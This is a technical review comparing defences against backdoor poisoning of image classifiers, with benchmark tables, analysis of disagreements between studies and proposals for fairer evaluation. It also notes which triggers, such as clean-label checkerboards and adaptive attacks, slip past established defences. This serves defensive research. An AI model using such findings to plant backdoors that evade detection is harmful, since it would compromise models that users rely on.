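Chance could explain the gap between Wang and colleagues' two results for Neural Cleanse. The standard deviations are 27.6 and 27.2 points. With ten attacks in each ensemble, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 51 points, which just includes zero.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 0.6%. If five attacks average 0.64%, none of them can be above 3.2%. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. Taking the *MM-BD* mean and standard deviation as the true values, the share of attacks at or below 3.2% is at most

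$$\frac{27.6^2}{27.6^2 + (38.5-3.2)^2} \approx 0.38$$

The probability of five such attacks in a row is then at most $0.38^5$, or about 0.8%.

Amplitude doesn't explain the gap by itself either. Li and colleagues used a fainter chessboard in their main experiment, but when they raised the amplitude to 3/255, as in the other two papers, Neural Cleanse left only 0.4%. In a separate test with 2,250 poisoned images, more than the 2,000 in *MM-BD*, it left 0.6%. They did not test the higher amplitude and the heavier poisoning together, so a combined effect remains possible.

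Neural Cleanse did much worse in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though it had five times as many clean images there.

The chessboard trigger's shape can't fully explain the gap between studies. Wang and colleagues blame trigger estimation, because Neural Cleanse searches for a patch and a chessboard is not one. But the same gap appears for BadNet, whose trigger is a patch. Neural Cleanse left an ASR of about 28% for BadNet in both of Wang and colleagues' papers, compared with 1.3% in Li and colleagues' tests.

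Li and colleagues might also have given Neural Cleanse a better trigger estimate, though this is conjecture. Their own defence searches for a patch when the trigger is a patch and for an additive change when it is a faint pattern. However, they ran the rival methods with the official code, which suggests that Neural Cleanse searched for a patch, and they don't say how it estimated the trigger.

Tuning is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues consider Neural Cleanse sensitive to its settings. Li and colleagues also found the rival methods sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and chose the settings that gave the best results, but they don't say how they defined "best". If they looked at ASR on images with the real trigger, they used information that a defender lacks, and 0.6% is closer to the best that Neural Cleanse can do than to what a user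 should expect. The evidence is indirect, because neither group compared tuned and untuned versions on the same models.

Tuning also doesn't explain why I-BAU did worse in the study that tuned it. Chance is a plausible explanation. If one backdoor survived at 97% and four fell to near zero, the average would be about 19%, close to the reported 19.7%. Li and colleagues give no standard deviation, so readers can't check this, but I-BAU left only 0.4% at the same nominal setting in their sweep.

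The two groups could settle much of the question by swapping models and code, so that each runs its version of Neural Cleanse on both sets of chessboard models. If Li and colleagues' version gives a low ASR on both sets, the settings explain the difference. If both versions give a low ASR on Li and colleagues' models, the attacks explain it. With ten models from one group and five from the other, this would take 30 runs, or about 20 minutes at the 41 seconds per model given in *MM-BD*.

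### How BNA corrects activations

Li and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate their own defence, batch normalization alteration (BNA). A trigger shifts the activations inside a backdoored model. For example, a unit's activations might be around 1 for clean images of dogs and around 3 for the same images with a trigger. In a model with no backdoor, the trigger hardly changes the activations. BNA is meant to undo the shift so that later layers receive roughly what the clean image would have produced.

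1. Search for a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, and flag the pairs for which an unusually small trigger is enough.
2. For each flagged target class, estimate one trigger from clean images of all its flagged source classes.
3. Add this trigger to the clean images, and record each unit's activations with and without it.
4. Adjust the units until the two sets of activations have similar distributions.

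For a unit with activation $z$, the adjusted output is

$$h(z) = \max\Big\{\min\Big\{\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\, \omega\Big\},\, v\Big\}$$

Here $\mu$ shifts the activation, $\sigma$ rescales it, and $\omega$ and $v$ are upper and lower limits. BNA chooses these values to minimise the total gap between the two distributions. To measure the gap, it divides the range of activations into intervals 0.1 wide. If $p_i$ is the share of clean activations in interval $i$, and $q_i$ the share of adjusted activations from images with the trigger, the gap for one unit is

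$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The shares change in jumps as activations cross from one interval to the next, so BNA replaces the counts with a smooth approximation in order to use gradient descent.

A ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale activations using a stored mean and standard deviation. BNA changes these stored values, fewer than 10,000 in all, but not the roughly 11 million trained weights.

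Li and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a simple two-class network whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. As the correction closes the gap between the distributions, recovered accuracy rises steadily, and at full correction it equals the accuracy on clean images of the source class. The proof assumes that the classifier is right more than half the time in each class, that the attack works more than half the time, and that the trigger doesn't make the images more varied. It also assumes an exact correction, whereas BNA relies on an estimate of the trigger.

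This mechanism suits the chessboard trigger better than capping does. Small rises spread over many units can stay below every cap, but BNA can subtract them if the estimated trigger causes similar rises.

Like MMDF, BNA leaves the backdoor in the original network, and it runs the corrected copy beside it. Suppose the detected target class is truck. If the original network predicts any other class, BNA keeps that prediction. If it predicts truck, BNA returns the corrected copy's prediction instead. If the two predictions differ, BNA also flags the image as likely to contain the trigger. On all-to-one chessboard attacks, this rule flagged 98.7% of images with the trigger and 11.4% of clean images from the target class.

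### BNA against six rivals

The table gives Li and colleagues' main results for all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class. Each cell shows ASR, then recovered accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | BadNet | Chessboard | Single pixel | Hello Kitty blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.7 / 4.0 | 96.9 / 2.9 | 89.1 / 10.2 | 97.3 / 2.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.3 / 85.3 | 0.6 / 83.1 | 3.4 / 83.6 | 4.9 / 55.9 |
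| I-BAU | 0.9 / 83.0 | 19.7 / 64.0 | 1.7 / 84.8 | 74.2 / 14.3 |
| ANP | 4.7 / 81.8 | 33.5 / 45.9 | 12.3 / 70.6 | 51.2 / 33.7 |
| NAD | 1.9 / 85.0 | 8.7 / 77.1 | 6.7 / 81.2 | 5.2 / 60.0 |
| ARGD | 3.7 / 82.2 | 1.0 / 86.6 | 9.6 / 79.3 | 7.8 / 41.8 |
| MCR | 14.5 / 75.7 | 60.2 / 31.5 | 1.4 / 85.7 | not tested |
| BNA | 1.4 / 88.4 | 1.3 / 87.9 | 1.0 / 88.6 | 12.8 / 62.5 |

BNA has the highest recovered accuracy in every column, though not always the lowest ASR, and it kept clean accuracy between 89% and 91%. On the chessboard trigger, Neural Cleanse closed the gap between activations further than BNA did but recovered fewer images. Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on only 1,000 images, which lowered clean accuracy to 87.4%, compared with 90.7% for BNA. A model that has become worse at classifying clean images is unlikely to do better on images with a trigger.

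The comparison favours BNA in one respect. Li and colleagues chose its trigger search to match the type of attack, and they lowered the detection threshold from 7 to 3 for WaNet, the warping attack, because the usual threshold missed it. A real defender doesn't know the type of attack, so they would have to run both kinds of search and pick a single threshold.

### From 100 clean images per class to ten

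Li and colleagues repeated the BadNet test with only ten clean images per class. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ACC, 100 images | ACC, 10 images | ASR, 100 images | ASR, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88.0 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
| I-BAU | 85.0 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 41.8 |
| ANP | 86.4 | 64.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| NAD | 88.1 | 87.3 | 1.9 | 88.8 |
| ARGD | 86.9 | 49.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
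| MCR | 87.5 | 86.5 | 14.5 | 80.8 |
| BNA | 90.3 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Among the rival defences, ANP and ARGD still stop the attack but ruin the model's clean accuracy, which a user would notice. NAD and MCR keep clean accuracy near 87% but leave the backdoor working on more than 80% of images with the trigger. A user has no such images, so they could not measure this failure.

BNA hardly changed, probably because it fits far fewer numbers and takes its targets from the original model's activations. In a test on photographs of 18 people from VGGFace2, again with ten clean images per class, BNA left a BadNet ASR of 0.5%, compared with 96.9% for Neural Cleanse and 97.4% for I-BAU. These tests cover only BadNet, so they don't show whether ten images are enough to estimate a chessboard trigger.

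### A benchmark of 16 defences

The benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues is much larger than these studies, covering 16 defences and 288 attack scenarios. They gave each defence 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, with ten random selections of images for each size. A complete grid would need $16 \times 288 \times 3 \times 10 = 138{,}240$ runs. They ran fewer, 122,236, probably because they tested Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10 and because one pruning method, CLP, uses no clean images.

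They took each defence's settings from the BackdoorBench software or the original paper and code, and did not tune them for each attack. This is closer to a user's situation than Li and colleagues' approach, but a defence whose default settings suit one dataset may do badly on another.

Two methods from 2018 serve as baselines: fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning on clean images. None of the other pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning on both ASR and recovery, at a small cost in clean accuracy. (SAU looks for image changes that fool both the original model and the one under repair, then trains the model to resist them.)

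Most defences varied widely in how well they worked against different attacks. The hardest attacks to defend against were Blended, which mixes a picture into the whole image, and SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each image. BadNets was the simplest attack in the test, but only FT-SAM and SAU gave consistent results against it. Triggers that change from image to image were generally easier to remove than fixed ones, although several recent defences specifically target the changing triggers.

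Defences in the benchmark also did not reliably work better when their assumptions matched the trigger. Some defences search for a trigger with a small total absolute change, which should suit patches, and others limit the trigger's L2 norm, which should suit faint patterns. Dunnett and colleagues found no significant advantage for the first group on patches, and limiting the L2 norm did not guarantee success against Blended or SSBA.

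**Results by poisoning ratio** varied less, as noted earlier, with FT-SAM as the main exception.

**The effect of clean-set size** depended on the kind of defence. With fewer clean images, the fine-tuning methods FT-SAM, NAD and PBE lost much more clean accuracy and recovered the correct label for fewer images with triggers. SAU was less affected. Results for most pruning methods changed little, although ANP's median ASR rose.

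Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern for both ANP and NAD. With ten images per class, ANP lost 22 points of clean accuracy and its ASR fell, while NAD kept its accuracy and its ASR rose. Both studies show that these methods need clean data, but they disagree about what goes wrong without it, possibly because of the settings. ANP, for example, needs a cut-off for how much of the network to delete. A strict cut-off would damage accuracy, and a lenient one would leave the backdoor in place.

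### How the benchmark shows spread

Dunnett and colleagues use box plots, which show the median, the middle half of the results and the more extreme values. Their overall plot combines every run of a defence into one box, so a long box could reflect differences between datasets, networks, attacks or clean sets. Other plots split the results by one factor at a time, such as the attack.

Even these boxes mix several sources of variation. The box for one attack covers 36 scenarios, with up to 30 runs of a defence in each. The ten repeats change only the clean images, so the benchmark has few attacks relative to its number of runs. An error bar based on the number of runs would therefore be much too small.

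### Do its rankings match the smaller studies?

Different studies mostly disagree about the same defence. In *MM-BD*, fine-pruning left an average ASR between 52% and 90% for the five triggers with several source classes. In the benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, no pruning method has a better median than fine-pruning. The choice of attacks explains at least part of this difference. In the MMAC paper, fine-pruning left an ASR of 86.5% for BadNet but only 0.4% for WaNet and 4.1% for an input-aware attack, which creates a separate trigger for each image. The benchmark's eight attacks include WaNet and the input-aware attack, and a median over such a set can look good even when the defence fails completely against BadNet.

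I-BAU was the best fine-tuning method in the MMAC paper, but in the benchmark it did worse than plain fine-tuning on ASR, recovery and clean accuracy. One likely reason is the amount of clean data. Wang and colleagues gave I-BAU 100 images, while most of the benchmark runs used two or ten per class. In Li and colleagues' BadNet test, reducing the clean set from 100 to ten images per class raised I-BAU's ASR from 1% to 42%.

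MM-BM also did much worse in the benchmark, where its median ASR was high. This may be partly because six of the eight attacks alter the whole image, as the chessboard trigger does, and such triggers can get past the caps. But MM-BM reduced WaNet's ASR to about 10% in the MMAC paper, so global triggers don't always defeat it. The benchmark also used other networks and datasets, which may matter too. Dunnett and colleagues point out that activations differ in scale between layers and networks, which makes it hard to set a single penalty on all the caps.

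Abad and colleagues found in their 2025 review that results vary from run to run, which is another reason two studies can rank the same defences differently even when they use the same attack.

The benchmark has no chessboard attacks, so it can't resolve the disagreement about Neural Cleanse and the chessboard trigger. It also leaves out BNA, whose results come only from the researchers who designed it.

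### What a fair comparison holds constant

Researchers should test every defence on the same saved models, because amplitude, poisoning and training all affect the result, even when the triggers have the same name. They should publish these models so that other groups can test new defences on them.

Each defence should also receive the same clean images, and any it sets aside to check accuracy should come from that set. Testing with 10, 100 and 500 images per class would show whether a method is better in general or only when clean data are plentiful.

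Comparisons should also give every defence the same information about the attack. *MM-BD* gave Neural Cleanse the true target class, which fine-pruning and NAD did not need. In Li and colleagues' tests, BNA used a search that matched the type of trigger. Researchers who want to test repair separately from detection can give every method the target class, but they should also report results without it.

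Tuning is the hardest part to equalise. Dunnett and colleagues note that a defender can't observe ASR or recovered accuracy and so can tune only for clean accuracy. That makes the weakest setting look best, since a method that changes nothing loses no accuracy. A better rule is to pick the strongest setting that lowers accuracy on held-out clean images by at most, say, two points. Even then, clean accuracy can stay high while the repair fails, as with NAD at ten images per class.

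Practice attacks let researchers tune a defence on ASR without using the test trigger. To test a defence on the chessboard trigger, they would choose its settings on models with the other four triggers, then run it on chessboard models without changing those settings. They would repeat this for each trigger. The practice models should also have different target classes from the test models. A user with no training data can't train practice models, but the designers of a defence can train them on a public dataset and publish the settings.

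Every method, including the researchers' own, needs the same tuning budget. With 20 settings per method and three practice models for each of the five triggers, tuning takes 300 runs. At 41 seconds each, that is about three and a half hours per method, and the same runs can be reused whichever trigger is held out. Slower methods would need more time, so researchers should state whether they equalised the number of settings or the computing time. They should also report each method's result with its default settings, to show how much of its score comes from tuning.

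## What do the five trigger types leave untested?

A defence could remove all five triggers in *MM-BD* and still fail against other well-known kinds of backdoor, because the five attacks have a lot in common. In each one, the attacker puts the same pattern in every poisoned image and gives those images a wrong label. The attacker can only add training data, not control the training itself, and doesn't tailor the attack to a particular defence. Most of the tests also use small CIFAR-10 images.

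### What the set omits

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that link images with text, explains that the warp in WaNet moves pixels instead of adding noise. Its effect depends on the picture, because shifting pixels barely changes a clear sky but alters the outline of a dog. A defender therefore can't describe the trigger as one patch or one list of brightness changes.

In an input-aware (or sample-specific) attack, a trigger made for one image isn't meant to work on another. Wang and colleagues point out that methods such as Neural Cleanse, which look for one shared pattern, easily fail against these attacks.

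Clean-label attacks leave no mislabelled pictures for anyone to find.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the user will run and designs the attack to get past it. No fixed list of triggers can cover this case, because the attack changes with the defence.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the gaps look wider still. Its categories also include attacks that edit a model's parameters directly, attacks that use everyday objects such as glasses as triggers, and attacks on tasks other than classification, such as locating objects in a scene.

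Wang and colleagues tested some of the omitted attacks, though outside their ten main ensembles. MM-BM, their capping method, cut ASR from 99.4% to 12.3% for an input-aware attack and from 96.5% to 8.7% for WaNet. Both attacks need more control over training than the chessboard does, but MM-BM was more effective against them. It left the chessboard working on more than 99% of images.

### A clean-label checkerboard

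Clean-label attacks can be much harder to defend against than those results suggest. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested established defences against a faint checkerboard that covers the whole picture. This trigger resembles the older chessboard trigger in *MM-BD*, but its poisoned images keep their correct labels. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, both in per cent. IN-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

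| Defence | CIFAR-10 | IN-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.72 / 94.55 | 83.76 / 69.94 |
| ABL | 97.63 / 91.37 | 84.39 / 67.83 |
| FT-SAM | 94.81 / 94.54 | 83.51 / 69.85 |
| ANP | 95.51 / 94.15 | 83.68 / 68.87 |
| D3 | 95.61 / 93.85 | 84.15 / 68.45 |

None of these defences lowered ASR by even one point. FT-SAM's failure is the most surprising, because FT-SAM was one of only two methods that gave consistent results against BadNets in the benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues.

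Two detectors also missed the backdoor. Neural Cleanse gave the CIFAR-10 model an anomaly score of 0.96, below its threshold of 2. *MM-BD* missed it because the target class's largest lead was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96.

Both detectors had done well on the older chessboard attack with several source classes. The whole difference can't be attributed to the labels, because the two attacks also differ in strength and in the amount of poisoning. The new attack's designers also ran these tests, so they had less reason than a defence's designers would to look for settings that make the detectors work.

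### What 183 defence papers tested

To find out which attacks researchers use, Abad and colleagues read defence papers from nine leading security and AI conferences, plus the papers on two popular defences published elsewhere, fine-pruning and STRIP. They recorded each paper's datasets, attacks, network designs, measures and assumptions about the defender in a single data file.

Most papers test between one and five attacks on about three datasets. The most common attacks, BadNets and Blend, both date from 2017. The newest of the five most common is SIG, the striped trigger. Abad and colleagues date it to 2021, but its original paper appeared in 2019, which strengthens their complaint that tests lag behind new attacks. They also found that researchers mostly overlook clean-label attacks, and that only 9 of the 183 papers measure how stealthy an attack is.

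Most of the tests also use small, simple images. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, while about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review's conclusion makes the stronger claim that 73% of defences use only MNIST or CIFAR-10. The weaker claim is more likely to be right, because a typical paper uses three datasets.

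The review is also inconsistent about adaptive attackers. Its introduction says that researchers almost never test against them, but by its own count 58% of defences were tested this way. Such testing is therefore more common than the introduction suggests, although the count doesn't measure the quality of the tests, and withstanding a weak adaptive attack proves little about a defence.

### Five attacks on three datasets

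Abad and colleagues then completed 2,798 runs of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs, about 15 defences and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (one computed pattern added to every image) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack).

The scores need to be compared with each attack's success rate (ASR) without a defence. This table gives that rate as a percentage, averaged over the four network designs.

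| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 59.3 | 88.1 |
| WaNet | 77.5 | 43.2 | 53.5 |
| AdvDoor | 4.0 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 0.1 | 68.7 | 0.9 |

AdvDoor and Narcissus failed on two of the three datasets, so only CIFAR-100 provides a real test of all five attacks.

On MNIST, the choice between BadNets, Blended and WaNet made little difference. The defences NAD and PDB (which plants its own harmless backdoor during training) left an ASR of about 10% to 18% and a clean accuracy of 92% to 99%.

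The trigger mattered much more on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for local and additive triggers, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, AIBD and Metasift achieved a low ASR only by cutting clean accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace, which also works during training, gave the most usable result, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. Without a defence, Narcissus had an ASR of only 69%, so about a third of its original success remained.

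On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked well. It kept clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success rate at 0.7% or below for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. But Metasift selects clean examples from the training data, so someone who has only the trained model can't use it.

Most other defences failed on ImageNet-1K for reasons unrelated to the trigger. After NAD, the models classified only 0.1% of clean images correctly, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Their average ASR was 50% even when the training data contained no poison, probably because some of them predicted the target class for every image. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Settings chosen for CIFAR-10 may not suit large photographs.

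The WaNet results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the review tested its defences against a much weaker version of the attack than they could face. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, WaNet had an average ASR of 48% before any defence. Tajalli and colleagues used the same attack, dataset and type of network and got 99.8% when they poisoned 5% of the data, and 91.7% when they poisoned 0.3%.

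### Are simple triggers out of date?

Abad and colleagues describe the usual choice of attacks as arguably outdated, and the results on clean-label attacks support this view. A defence tested only on simple triggers may fail completely on a newer one, but there is still a good case for keeping the simple triggers.

One reason to test easy triggers such as BadNets is that defences sometimes fail on them. In the same review, a method that clusters training images to filter out poison left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 98% with no defence.

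The same thing happens with repair after training. Fine-pruning can remove WaNet and still fail on BadNets. In one set of tests by Iwahana and colleagues, another pruning method, RNP, did roughly the opposite, with BadNets at 0.1% and WaNet at 52%. Attacks don't fall on one scale from easy to hard, so a defence that passes a "hard" test may still fail an "easy" one.

Simple triggers also make failures easier to explain, because some pairs differ mainly in one respect. BadNet and unicolour differ in patch content, BadNet and the small blend in opacity, and the single pixel and the chessboard in how widely the change is spread. The last two pairs would be better controlled if the amounts of poison matched within each pair.

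WaNet and BadNet, by contrast, differ in area, visibility and training procedure. Wang and colleagues also used a different network for WaNet. If a defence removes one and not the other, it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible.

How much the omitted attacks matter depends on the attacker. Someone who can only slip images into a company's training data is close to the attacker that the five triggers assume, although they could also use a clean-label attack. Many advanced attacks require control of training, which Wang and colleagues consider realistic in only a few situations, such as an insider or a malicious contractor. But a user who downloads a model from a stranger faces a similar risk, because the stranger controlled its training. For that user, testing a defence against the simple triggers is necessary but far from sufficient.

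### More attacks without more coverage

Testing more attacks can leave the same gaps. Suppose researchers add five more small patches to the *MM-BD* set, such as a white square, a black square and three new noise patterns. With MM-BM, the BadNet and unicolour patches had an average ASR of 5.5%. If the new patches have the same average, MM-BM's mean ASR over all trigger types falls from 26% to 16%, even though the defence hasn't improved and the chessboard still works on 99% of images.

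Neural Cleanse unlearning did far worse on unicolour-M than on BadNet-M, so similar attacks aren't always redundant. Another patch trigger is worth adding if it would help answer a specific question, such as whether flat colour or low contrast caused that gap.

Abad and colleagues similarly recommend testing defences against attacks with different properties, both old and new, and consider the number of attacks less important.

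### Choosing additions by property

We can look for gaps by asking whether the trigger changes a small area or the whole image, whether it is the same in every image, and whether the poisoned images have wrong labels.

| Attack | Area changed | Same in every image? | Labels of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel, BadNet, unicolour, small blend | Small | Yes | Wrong |
| Chessboard, whole-picture blend | Whole image | Yes | Wrong |
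| WaNet | Whole image | Same warp, different effect on pixels | Wrong |
| Input-aware | Varies | No | Wrong |
| SIG | Whole image | Yes | Correct |

The *MM-BD* set fills only the first two rows. Adding WaNet, an input-aware attack and SIG would fill the other three. Adding a whole-picture blend would put a second attack beside the chessboard, which could still help show whether the chessboard is hard to remove because it is global or because it is faint.

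The main benchmark in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) covers three different rows with only three attacks: BadNet, WaNet and an input-aware attack. It has no clean-label attack, so a fourth should be SIG or something similar rather than another patch.

Researchers need to check how an attack works before they place it in such a table. For example, Abad and colleagues list Narcissus as sample-specific, but Yang, Huang and colleagues describe it as a universal trigger, one pattern for all images. If Yang, Huang and colleagues are right, the review has no attack that makes a separate trigger for each image.

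The table also omits what happens inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the picture, the model's internal activations and its parameters. Patch and blend attacks tended to leave large traces in the activations and parameters, which may favour defences that inspect them. Attacks designed to make their activations resemble clean ones left small traces there, but not in both of the other places, and no family of attacks left small traces in all three. Abad and colleagues had earlier cited Grond, a clean-label attack, as one that hides in all three. In the newer measurements, Grond's traces in the parameters were generally small, but clean-label attacks as a group changed the picture a lot.

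Any attack added to the comparison also has to work before a defence is applied. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, Adap-Patch, one of the attacks designed to hide in the activations, had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the data poisoned. At the same poisoning rate, its ASR was 3% or lower on three other datasets. A defence that did nothing would look almost perfect on those datasets if judged by ASR.

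Training ten models for each of the three additions would take 17.5 hours at 35 minutes per model. Input-aware attacks take longer because they also train a network that generates the triggers.

Chessboard and SIG differ in pattern and strength as well as labels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of labels. Researchers could instead use the same pattern in a relabelled and a clean-label attack, and compare defences only where the two attacks have a similar ASR before defence.

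An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, so each defence faces a different test. Researchers should therefore report these results separately and not average the scores across defences. They should also state what the attacker knew and controlled, and how much computation the attack used, because a defence can survive only because little effort went into breaking it.
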